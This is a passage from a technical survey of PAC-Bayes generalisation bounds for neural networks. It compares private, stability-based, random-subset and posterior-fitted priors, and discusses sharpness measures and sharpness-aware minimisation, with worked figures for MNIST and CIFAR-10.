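The inverse temperature τ sets how strongly the two distributions favour low error. Catoni calls this method localisation, because P concentrates on weights with low risk instead of spreading over the whole space. The ordinary theorem allows such a distribution-dependent prior, but KL(Q‖P) contains the unknown risk R.

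Catoni replaces R with R̂ in the divergence and keeps track of the error this causes. The error is at most τ times the gap between risk and empirical risk, averaged over samples. That gap is what the bound was meant to limit, so it now appears on both sides of the inequality. Moving it to one side gives, for τ below n/2,

average of R(Q) ≤ (average of R̂(Q)) / (1 − 2τ/n),

where both averages run over samples. The divergence has disappeared and a multiplying factor has taken its place. At n = 60,000 the factor is 1.03 for τ = 1,000 and 1.5 for τ = 10,000, and it becomes infinite at τ = 30,000. A sharper version of the inequality extends the range to τ = n. Catoni also proves local bounds that hold with high probability, but warns that local bounds improve on ordinary ones only in favourable cases, presumably when the sample is large for the complexity of the model.

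Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, studied the same pair of distributions. Their limit on the divergence follows from Jensen's inequality, which removes the unknown normalising constants:

KL(Q‖P) ≤ τ [ R(Q) − R̂(Q) ] + τ [ R̂(P) − R(P) ].

The square-root PAC-Bayes bound limits both brackets, since it holds for every distribution at once, including P itself. Writing L for ln(2√n/δ) and solving for the divergence gives

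KL(Q‖P) ≤ τ√(2L/n) + τ²/(2n).

(Dziugaite and Roy print L outside the square root, which is still valid but slightly looser.) The right-hand side contains nothing unknown. The table evaluates it for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. The third column assumes no training errors, which is unrealistic at small τ. The last column shows how many random labels Q would reproduce if p₀ gave every labelling of the images the same probability:

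| τ | Limit on KL in nats | kl limit on risk if Q makes no training errors | Random labels that Q reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 | 0.06% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,008 | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| 60,000 | 31,050 | 40.4% | 23.2% |
| 100,000 | 85,080 | 75.8% | 37.0% |
| 300,000 | 755,000 | 100% | 94.3% |

Under Q, correcting one training error multiplies the density of a weight vector by e^(τ/n). At τ = 3,000 this factor is 1.05, so memorising a single label barely raises the density. But a rule that lowers the error rate from 90% to 12% corrects 46,800 images, which multiplies the density by e^2,340. A Gibbs posterior with small τ can therefore learn what many examples have in common without learning much about any one of them.

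Fitting the remaining difficult images requires a larger τ, at which the bound is too loose to be useful because it must also hold for random labels. In Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST experiments, networks trained on random labels began to overfit heavily once τ exceeded the number of training images. With real labels, the gap between training and test error grew at intermediate values of τ and then shrank, but the bound kept rising until it was vacuous.

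### Choosing the prior by a differentially private procedure

To distinguish real labels from random ones, a bound has to keep the actual divergence instead of replacing it with a limit that covers every D. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy did this with differential privacy, a definition developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, and for any set B of possible outputs,

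Pr[ output from S is in B ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ output from S′ is in B ].

Replacing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1.

If such a procedure chooses the prior P_S from the whole sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ) ] / n + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ) / 2n ).

The proof compares P_S with a prior chosen by the same procedure from an independent sample S′. The ordinary theorem covers the second prior because it does not depend on S. When the prior comes from S instead, privacy limits the probability that the bound fails to at most e^k times its previous value, plus a small added probability. The proof compensates for the factor by starting with a failure probability e^k times smaller, which adds k nats to the penalty.

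A crude argument replaces all n examples one at a time and gives k = εn. At ε = 0.1 and n = 60,000, that is 6,000 nats. A sharper result by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gives ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(4/δ)/2), which is only 336 nats. At δ = 0.05 the two extra terms in the theorem have the following effect on a classifier with 2% training errors:

| ε | Added to the right-hand side | Equivalent in nats | kl limit if KL(Q‖P_S) = 0 |
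|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0056 | 336 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.506 | 30,400 | 45.1% |

Without the extra terms, the limit would be 2.3%. A privacy level of 0.1 therefore keeps the bound useful, but a level of 1 removes most of the guarantee it could give.

Drawing weights from a Gibbs posterior is one way to choose them privately. If the loss ranges over an interval of length Δ, replacing one example changes τR̂(w) by at most τΔ/n. The change affects both the unnormalised density and the normalising constant, so a single draw is private with ε = 2τΔ/n. With the error rate as the loss and n = 60,000, τ can be 3,000 at ε = 0.1 and 30,000 at ε = 1. The draw then becomes the centre of a Gaussian prior. The whole Gibbs posterior would not qualify as a private prior, because the sample determines its exact shape.

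Dziugaite and Roy tested this on 50,000 MNIST images with a fully connected network that had 600 units in each hidden layer. They trained in two stages. The first, at τ = 1,000, produced the centre of the prior. The second used a larger τ and produced a Gibbs posterior relative to that prior. Their loss was a cross-entropy confined to a range of 4, so ε was 0.16 and the privacy terms added about 0.014. The results were:

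| τ in the second stage | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |
| 300,000 | 4% | 100% | 100% |

(The paper prints the last test error as 4, evidently a typo for 0.04.) The private prior gives a useful bound over a wider range of τ, but the bound rises while the test error falls. This is partly a numerical problem. The divergence of a Gibbs posterior contains a normalising constant that has no closed form, so Dziugaite and Roy estimated it from 100,000 networks drawn from the prior. Hardly any of these networks have a low training error, which makes the estimate of the divergence far too high.

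They studied the method in more detail on an artificial task with 50 training examples and a small network. The private bound still tracked the test error on this task at values of τ where the bound of Lever and colleagues was already vacuous.

### What the privacy claim assumes about the sampler

Nobody knows how to sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior of a large network. Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each step of SGD. With suitable step sizes, the distribution of its weights approaches the Gibbs posterior as the number of steps grows. But after a finite number of steps, the available proofs guarantee only a weaker form of privacy, at a level too weak to give a useful bound.

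Their solution does not require SGLD itself to be private. Suppose that its weights lie within a distance r of an exact, private draw, and that the prior has width σ. The bound remains valid if one adds at most

r²/(2σ²) + (r/σ) √( 2 KL(Q‖P_S) )

to the divergence. (The published proof uses the average distance of draws from Q to the centre of the prior, and its estimate of that distance fails for more than one weight. Only the shift in Q's mean matters, which gives the formula here.) With a divergence of 5,000 nats and r = σ, the addition is about 100 nats. In the invented network with a million weights and σ = 0.03, all the weights together would have to lie within 0.03 of an exact draw, although the noise in the prior displaces them by about 30.

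Dziugaite and Roy therefore assume that SGLD can get as close as desired to the Gibbs posterior if it runs for long enough with a suitable step size. They measure closeness by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance between draws from two distributions when the draws are paired to make that distance as small as possible. Existing convergence results hold only under conditions on the loss, and the number of steps needed may grow exponentially with τ.

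The distance cannot be measured in a real training run. Dziugaite and Roy instead checked whether any bound fell below the test error, which would have revealed a problem, and none did. They acknowledge that the bounds may have been loose enough to hide a failure to converge. The 21% figure is therefore a guaranteed bound only if the assumption holds.

### Centring the prior on a stable algorithm's average output

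Another approach avoids private sampling by using a prior that nobody needs to compute. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, centred P on the average of the learned weights over all possible samples and Q on the weights learned from the actual sample. Both have width σ, so the divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². The remaining step is to show that this distance is small.

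Let c be the largest distance that the learned weights can move when someone replaces one example, whatever the rest of the sample and whatever the replacement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned weights lie within

√n · c · ( 1 + √( ½ ln(1/δ) ) )

of their average. The factor is √n instead of n because the examples are independent, so their effects accumulate like the steps of a random walk. Substituting this distance into a version of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

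kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ (nc²/2σ²) ( 1 + √( ½ ln(1/δ) ) )² + ln((n + 1)/δ) ] / n.

For support vector machines, c is at most 2/(λn), where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and the input features have length at most 1. The divergence then shrinks as the sample grows. Rivasplata and colleagues tested this bound against one whose prior was centred on zero, using two small data sets of 768 and 7,200 examples. On the smaller data set, the stability bound was tighter in almost every setting with a strong penalty on the weights. It loosened as the penalty weakened, because the learned weights then depended more on single examples. Earlier stability bounds were vacuous in nearly all the settings, and the researchers suggest that theirs may be the first to give non-trivial values.

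This requirement is hard for a neural network to meet. In the invented network, with n = 60,000 and σ = 0.03, a divergence of 5,000 nats at 95% confidence requires c to be at most 0.0052. Replacing any one image, even with a mislabelled or meaningless one, must then move the million weights by a total distance of at most 0.0052, while training moves them by 20.

A support vector machine meets such a requirement because its training objective has a single minimum, which shifts only slightly when one example changes. A neural network's objective has many minima, and changing one image in an early batch can lead SGD towards a different one. Experiments cannot establish c either, because c is the maximum over all samples and all replacements, while training on pairs of samples that differ in one image shows only how far the weights moved in those cases. In 2018 the researchers left the stability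 coefficients of networks trained by SGD to future work.

### Any data-dependent prior, if the moment is under control

The 2020 theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues permits any prior P_S and replaces the usual 2√n with the true exponential moment ξ. Proving an upper limit on ξ for a particular data-dependent prior therefore gives a valid bound. Privacy and stability are two ways of keeping ξ small.

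They did this for a prior with density proportional to p₀(w) e^(−τR̂(w)), which uses the empirical risk on the entire sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, a posterior Q produced by any given learning method satisfies

R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P_S) + 2(1 + 2τ/√n) + ln((1 + √e)/δ) ] / √n.

If Q equals P_S, the divergence is zero and only the penalty for using the sample in the prior remains. At n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this penalty is 9 percentage points for τ = 1,000 and 69 points for τ = 10,000, and it makes the bound vacuous from about τ = 14,600. For the same Gibbs posterior at τ = 10,000, the bound of Lever and colleagues limits the gap to about 9 points. The newer bound is more flexible because Q need not be a Gibbs posterior, but each nat of divergence adds 0.4 points to the bound, so Q has to stay very close to the prior.

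The same paper gives an example with the squared loss, which is unbounded. For linear predictors, one can calculate the moment exactly, even if the prior's width depends on the data. The result involves the difference between the inputs' sample covariance and their true covariance, so evaluating it still requires some knowledge of D.

*Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) applies the general inequality to Gaussian priors centred on the output of a stable algorithm rather than on its average output. The prior can therefore be centred on the trained weights if the algorithm that produced them is stable enough. If Q is the same Gaussian, the divergence is zero and the whole penalty comes from the moment term, as it did for the network that memorised random labels.

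### Hiding only which example of each pair was used

In the random-subset setting, which Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced in 2020, the analyst arranges 2n labelled examples in n pairs and tosses a fair coin for each pair to choose which example goes into the training set. The prior may depend on all 2n examples, including their labels, but not on the results of the tosses. Catoni had used a similar idea in *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning* (2006), where the prior may depend on a sample extended by unlabelled "shadow" examples, provided that it treats certain examples interchangeably.

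The ordinary proof averages over samples drawn from D. Here the pairs stay fixed and the average runs over the coin tosses, which are independent of the prior by construction. For a fixed weight vector, exchanging the two members of a pair reverses that pair's contribution to the difference between the training error and the error on the unused half. The difference is therefore zero on average, and large differences are rare. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Fast-Rate Loss Bounds via Conditional Information Measures with Applications to Neural Networks*, derive from this that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

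error of Q on the unused half ≤ R̂(Q) + √( 2 [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(√n/δ) ] / (n − 1) ).

(Their earlier paper, *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020), contained similar bounds, but they later found an incorrect step in its proofs.) They also derive a version without the square root, which multiplies the training error by 1.795 and the divergence per example by 2.98. It tended to be tighter on MNIST and looser on FashionMNIST.

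The ideal prior averages the posteriors over all 2ⁿ possible outcomes of the coin tosses. Its expected divergence cannot exceed n ln 2, or 0.69 nats per training example, because the tosses contain no more information than that. Training 2ⁿ networks is impossible, so Hellström and Durisi trained ten on overlapping halves of the 2n examples and centred P on their average weights. They then trained the network itself by SGD on the half chosen by the coins, and added as much noise to both P and Q as they could without changing the error rate by more than a set amount.

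With all 60,000 training images, so n = 30,000, the best bounds were 15% for LeNet-5 on MNIST, 19% for a fully connected network on MNIST, and 35% for LeNet-5 on FashionMNIST. These are close to the 13%, 18% and 36% that Hellström and Durisi quote from the June 2020 version of Dziugaite and colleagues' paper, which used priors trained on part of the data. As in that paper, the bounds loosened when training continued to very low error. Allowing more noise tightened the bounds but raised the test error.

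With random labels on the two-class version of MNIST, the square-root bound was 11.67, far above the highest possible error rate of 1. That value implies a divergence of about 67 nats per training example, almost 100 times the maximum for the ideal prior. Evidently, a Gaussian based on ten networks approximated the average over all the coin tosses poorly.

These bounds limit the error on the unused half instead of the risk. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between the two and adds only 0.7 percentage points for 30,000 examples at 95% confidence. But the unused half is already a labelled test set, so the analyst could measure the error of Q on it and add the same 0.7 points, with no prior or divergence. The random-subset bound is therefore useful for studying how strongly a network depends on the choice of its training examples, but not for certifying its error rate.

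Of the methods compared below, it is also the only one with published bounds for networks trained by ordinary SGD:

| Method | What the prior may depend on | Price | Can it be computed for a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by true risk | D | Up to τ²/(2n) nats, plus a smaller term | The limit is easy to compute, but applies only to an exact Gibbs posterior |
| Differential privacy | The whole sample, through a private choice | ε²/2 on the right-hand side, plus a smaller term | Only by assuming that the sampler has converged |
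| Stability | D | About 5.6 · nc²/(2σ²) nats at 95% confidence | Only with a proven limit on c, which is hard to obtain for SGD |
| General theorem | The whole sample, in any way | ln ξ in place of ln(2√n) | Only with a proven limit on ξ |
| Random subset | All 2n examples, but not the coin tosses | Half of the labelled examples, plus the divergence | Yes |

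## What does a bound show when its prior is adjusted to the finished network?

If someone adjusts the prior to a trained network without correcting for it, the PAC-Bayes formula no longer gives an upper limit on the network's risk, so a low value doesn't guarantee low error on new data. A high value can still rule out a whole family of priors, and some related quantities help to predict which of two networks generalises better.

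### Adjustments with and without a correction

A posterior-dependent prior has a centre, scale or shape that someone has adjusted to the finished network without correcting the bound. In the extreme case, the prior equals the posterior and the divergence is zero. In a milder and more common version, the centre stays at the random initial weights and only the widths are adjusted to the trained network. The result looks more like an ordinary bound because the divergence is positive and still increases with how far training moved the weights.

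Many valid bounds also use a prior whose scale was tuned after training, but they include a correction for the tuning. Pitas, for example, used the same kind of grid and union bound as Dziugaite and Roy. For one scale shared by all weights, the union bound typically adds about a dozen nats at most, and rounding the best variance of a million-weight network to a grid with 1% steps adds about 6 more. Omitting this correction is a formal error, but the corrected bound would be almost the same. With a separate scale for each weight, however, the correction is millions of nats.

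### The best-fitting width for each weight

Let Δ_i be the distance between the centres of P and Q for weight i, s_i² the variance of Q, and v_i the variance of P. With independent Gaussian noise, this weight contributes

½ [ (s_i² + Δ_i²)/v_i − 1 + ln(v_i/s_i²) ]

to KL(Q‖P). If v_i is too small, the trained value is very improbable under the prior. If v_i is too large, the prior spreads its probability over values far from any that Q uses. Setting the derivative with respect to v_i to zero gives the best compromise,

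v_i = s_i² + Δ_i².

With this variance, the first two terms cancel and the total divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ ln( 1 + Δ_i²/s_i² ).

Dziugaite and colleagues use this formula in an appendix, but the printed version omits the square on Δ_i. That must be a misprint, because without it the logarithm would be undefined for any weight that training reduced by more than s_i².

The next table compares the fitted width with a preset width equal to the noise in Q:

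| Movement of the weight, in units of its noise | KL with the preset width | KL with the fitted width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 nats | 0.005 nats |
| 1 | 0.50 nats | 0.35 nats |
| 3 | 4.5 nats | 1.2 nats |
| 10 | 50 nats | 2.3 nats |

Fitting the prior to the finished network hardly changes the divergence for weights that moved much less than their noise. For weights that moved much further, it makes the penalty grow logarithmically with distance instead of quadratically. The divergence from a fitted prior therefore depends on how the movement is distributed among the weights, whereas the divergence from a preset prior depends only on the total distance if all the widths are equal.

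### The million-weight network with a fitted prior

In the invented example, training moved a million weights a total distance of 20, with noise of 0.03 on each, and the preset prior gave a divergence of 222,000 nats. If every weight moved the same distance, fitting the prior's widths to the finished network reduces the divergence only to the 184,000 nats found earlier.

Now suppose that 10,000 of the weights moved by 0.2 each and the others did not move. The total distance is still 20, so the preset prior still gives 222,000 nats. The fitted prior has a width of about 0.2 for the weights that moved and 0.03 for the rest. Each weight that moved contributes 1.9 nats and the others contribute nothing, so the total is about 19,000 nats.

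This prior contains information that nobody had before training, namely which 1% of the weights would move. There are about e^56,000 ways to choose 10,000 weights from a million, so the union bound adds about 56,000 nats. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Prior | Penalty in nats | Gap in the square-root form | kl limit on risk with no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 0.03 for every weight | 222,000 | 1.36 | 97.5% |
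| Fitted widths, no correction | 19,000 | 0.40 | 27% |
| Fitted widths, with the choice of weights included | 75,000 | 0.79 | 71% |

The 27% limit has no justification. The 71% limit is valid once one adds a few more nats for the number of moving weights and the two widths. It is well below the original 97.5%, so a prior that allows for concentrated movement helps. An analyst could obtain much the same bound from a single prior fixed in advance, in which each weight independently has a 1% chance of having the wide prior width. In a real network every weight moves by a different amount, and specifying all the fitted widths would take far more nats than specifying which weights moved.

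### A fitted prior for memorised labels

The uncorrected formula can also give a plainly false limit, even when the prior stays centred at the initial weights. Suppose 60,000 images are known in advance, and their labels are drawn at random from ten options. The images are divided into 20,000 groups of three, so each group has 1,000 possible labellings. A classifier has one weight for each labelling of each group, 20 million in all, and every weight starts at zero. For each group, the classifier returns the labelling with the largest weight.

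Training raises the weight of the observed labelling in each group to eight times the noise level and leaves the other weights unchanged. The classifier then reproduces the training labels almost perfectly, because the noise changes the answer for fewer than one group in 100,000. With fitted widths, each group adds ½ ln 65, or 2.09 nats, to the KL divergence, for a total of about 41,700 nats. The kl formula then bounds the error rate at about 50%.

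However, the classifier is wrong on 90% of freshly drawn labels for the same images. The fitted widths show which weight moved in each group, which is enough to identify all three labels. Specifying one weight out of 1,000 in each of the 20,000 groups adds 138,000 nats and raises the limit to 95%, which is correctly above the 90% error rate.

### What a deliberately invalid calculation can rule out

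For a given Q and a given centre, no Gaussian prior with independent noise has a smaller divergence than the fitted one. The fitted result is therefore the best that any valid prior of this form could achieve. If even that result is vacuous, better prior widths will not help. A good fitted result is much less informative, because there may be no valid prior that comes close to it.

Pitas used the calculation in this way, as a "sanity check" that cannot prove generalisation. He kept the centres of P and Q fixed and chose both sets of variances to minimise an approximation of the training loss plus β times the divergence. The approximation treats the loss near the trained weights as quadratic. If h_i is its curvature along weight i, the best variance for Q is

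s_i² = 2β / ( h_i + √( h_i² + 4βh_i/Δ_i² ) ),

and the best variance for P again exceeds it by exactly Δ_i². Greater curvature means that the loss rises faster when the weight changes, so Q becomes narrower.

On MNIST, fitting the prior as well as the posterior improved the bounds by a further 5–10%, but they were still far from tight. On CIFAR-10, every bound remained vacuous. Unless the approximation was badly wrong, the widths of the prior were not the main obstacle to a non-vacuous bound on CIFAR-10.

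Pitas questioned the assumption that the noise on each weight is independent. He then allowed the noise to be correlated among the weights of each unit and returned to a preset form of prior. For classifiers with low to medium training error, this improved on the invalid results by 8.2% on ten-class MNIST, 7.5% with five classes and 4.4% with two. A richer posterior helped more than choosing ideal widths for an independent-noise prior. Pitas could not have reached this conclusion without the invalid calculation.

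Dziugaite and colleagues applied the fitted prior to networks trained by SGD on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They centred Q on the SGD weights and trained its noise levels to minimise the bound. The prior's variances followed automatically. They repeated this with priors whose centres had been trained on different fractions of the data.

When the prior was built without data, fitting its variances lowered the bound substantially, but the benefit shrank as a larger share of the data went into building it. At the shares that gave the lowest bounds with an ordinary prior, fitting the variances made little or no difference. The noise levels in Q stayed nearly equal across weights, even though the method allowed them to differ. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that separate prior variances offer little advantage over a shared one.

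The formula suggests why. A centre trained on much of the data is close to the final weights, so most weights move only a small distance from it compared with the noise. For those weights, the fitted and preset widths give nearly the same divergence. With an untrained centre, more weights move far enough for the logarithm to make the fitted divergence noticeably smaller. The apparent gain from an uncorrected fit is therefore largest for priors centred on the initial weights, where valid bounds are loosest and researchers have the most reason to want tighter ones.

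Pitas found that fitting helps an untrained prior modestly, while Dziugaite and colleagues found a large gain. They used different networks, and Pitas calculated the variances from estimated curvature while Dziugaite and colleagues trained them directly, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Sharpness as the noise a network tolerates

Small changes to the weights raise the training error more quickly at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. One way to measure sharpness, based on PAC-Bayes bounds, is to find the largest noise level σ that can be added to the weights without raising the training error much, and to use σ as the width of both the prior P and the posterior Q. A flatter minimum allows a larger σ and so a smaller divergence between P and Q.

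Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this idea along with many others. For each network, a binary search found the largest σ at which the average training error of the noisy copies was at most 10%. With w for the trained weights, w₀ for the initial ones and m for the number of training examples, their PAC-Bayes measure is

‖w − w₀‖²/(4σ²) + ln(m/δ) + 10.

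The bound divides this quantity by m − 1 and places it under a square root, although one printed version omits the division. The 10 corrects for choosing σ after training. The search covered fewer than 20,000 preset values, and ln 20,000 is 9.9. Because the bound includes this correction, its prior is not posterior-dependent, even though σ is chosen after training.

Other versions drop parts of the bound. One keeps only 1/σ². Another makes the noise on each weight proportional to the weight's size. A third replaces random noise with the most damaging change of a given size, which the researchers searched for by gradient ascent. These quantities need not be bounds if the aim is only to rank networks.

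Rescaling the weights can change σ without changing the classifier, so Jiang and colleagues merged the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before measuring anything.

### How well sharpness ranks networks

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, mostly on CIFAR-10. The main set varied seven settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rate, with three options for each. They stopped training every network at the same low loss, so differences in training error could not predict much. They then ranked the networks by each measure and compared that ranking with the ranking by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error.

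They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree on every pair of networks, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A single correlation over all networks can mislead, because a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They also calculated the correlation among networks that differ in just one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this stricter test.

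The averages over five repetitions on CIFAR-10 include:

| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Noise tolerance alone, 1/σ² | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, prior centred on the initial weights | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, prior centred on zero | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Noise tolerance relative to weight size | 0.36 | 0.32 |
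| PAC-Bayes measure with relative noise, centred on the initial weights | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Worst-case tolerance relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| True gap plus random error of about 2 percentage points | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The best sharpness measure is impressive. Its correlation of 0.48 means it orders about 74% of pairs correctly, and when only one setting changes at a time, it does slightly better than a noisy measurement of the true gap.

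But this success comes from the noise tolerance, not from the PAC-Bayes bound as a whole. Networks that moved further from their initial weights tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, the opposite of what the bound suggests. Dividing the squared distance by σ² therefore combines a useful predictor with a misleading one, and the complete measure centred on the initial weights ranks networks hardly better than chance. With relative noise, the complete measure tends to rank them in reverse order. Leaving out the distance term improves the rankings, although the theorem needs that term to give a guarantee.

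Correlations also do not show that flatness causes good generalisation, because other changes, such as changing the batch size, might affect both. Jiang and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical test that holds up to two settings fixed. In that test, worst-case tolerance relative to weight size still carried more information about the generalisation gap than the other sharpness measures they reported, but the test cannot exclude every common cause.

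Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the use of averages, arguing that a theory has not explained generalisation if it works for most changes but fails completely for some. They tested 24 measures from the earlier study on pairs of networks that differed in one setting (learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples, or data set). For each pair of settings, they trained ten networks on each side and checked how often each measure predicted the direction of the change in the generalisation gap. They made about 1.6 million comparisons in all.

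Each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction. This standard is severe, since a single bad case is enough to fail, but most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Changes in width and depth were difficult for all 24, though some measures based on PAC-Bayes were reliable over a large share of the cases tested. One measure of relative noise tolerance handled an increase from three to four layers well but failed completely for an increase from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth occurred on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

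Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from random variation. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues discarded pairs whose gaps were too similar to tell apart, which left only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons. The earlier study kept such pairs. Most of its networks also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, while the later study's networks did not.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also addresses the problem that existing sharpness measures often correlate only weakly with generalisation. It proposes measuring how unevenly the curvature of the loss is spread across directions, and reports strong rank correlations between this measure and generalisation. Even a perfect ranking would not limit the risk of any one network, because two networks would be ranked the same way whether their generalisation gaps were 1% and 2% or 30% and 60%.

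### Sharpness-aware minimisation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method based on sharpness. At each step, the method looks for the weight change of length at most ρ that most increases the training loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss at that point. The paper supports this with a PAC-Bayes theorem that bounds the risk by the highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ.

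The prior in the proof is a Gaussian centred on zero, and its best scale depends on the trained weights. The proof uses the nearest value to that scale from a preset grid and corrects for this choice with a union bound like Dziugaite and Roy's. With one shared scale, the correction is only a few dozen nats. The theorem also assumes that adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights does not lower their true risk.

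The weakness is the size of the penalty. For d weights of total length ‖w‖ and noise of typical length ρ, the best shared scale gives

KL(Q‖P) ≈ (d/2) ln( 1 + ‖w‖²/ρ² ).

Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network had 471,000 weights, which formed a vector of length about 24 at initialisation. At that length, a typical setting of ρ = 0.05 gives a divergence of about 2.9 million nats. With 60,000 examples, the square-root form of the bound is vacuous unless the divergence is below 120,000 nats, which would require a ρ of about 29, more than the length of the weight vector. The theorem is valid and may have inspired a good training method, but it does not explain the accuracy of networks trained at ordinary settings.

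### Training the prior and the posterior together

Training may use any objective, including one with a posterior-dependent prior, because the objective affects only Q. A researcher could minimise the training loss plus the fitted divergence and then certify the result with a prior fixed in advance. The fitted divergence would act as a regulariser, a penalty that favours moving a few weights a long way over moving many weights slightly, as the fall from 184,000 to 19,000 nats in the invented example shows. Experiments would have to test whether this helps on real data, but the certificate would be valid either way.

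*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* goes further and trains the prior and the posterior on the same examples. It justifies this with the ε-net correction described earlier, which stays small because the prior has few adjustable parameters. For a 20-layer network with one prior scale per layer and 1,000 grid values each, a simple union bound would add 138 nats. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this adds less than 0.003 to the right-hand side of the kl bound.

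A joint training method gives a valid bound only if the final calculation includes the correction, even when the training objective omits it as a small constant.

### Four ways to choose a prior

The table sets posterior-dependent priors beside the valid alternatives, with error bounds for ten-class tasks:

| Prior | Guarantee | Typical bounds | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the sample | Upper limit on risk, using all n examples | Gaussian around the initial weights: about 30% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10. Short descriptions: 11.6% and 58% | Certifying a network without held-out data; studying how much it learned from the sample |
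| Trained on part of the data | Upper limit on risk, using only the remaining examples | 1.4–3.1% on MNIST and 17–23% on CIFAR-10 | Certification, though a test set usually gives a tighter limit; studying the influence of the remaining examples |
| Adjusted to the sample, with a correction | Upper limit on risk, if the correction is complete and its assumptions hold | Almost unchanged when tuning one shared scale; 21% on MNIST for a private prior, assuming that the sampler converges | Tuning a few settings of the prior; studying stability |
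| Adjusted to the finished network, with no correction | None | Any value down to almost zero, including 0.015% for a network with 90% error | Finding the limits of a family of priors; ranking networks, if experiments support it; regularising training |
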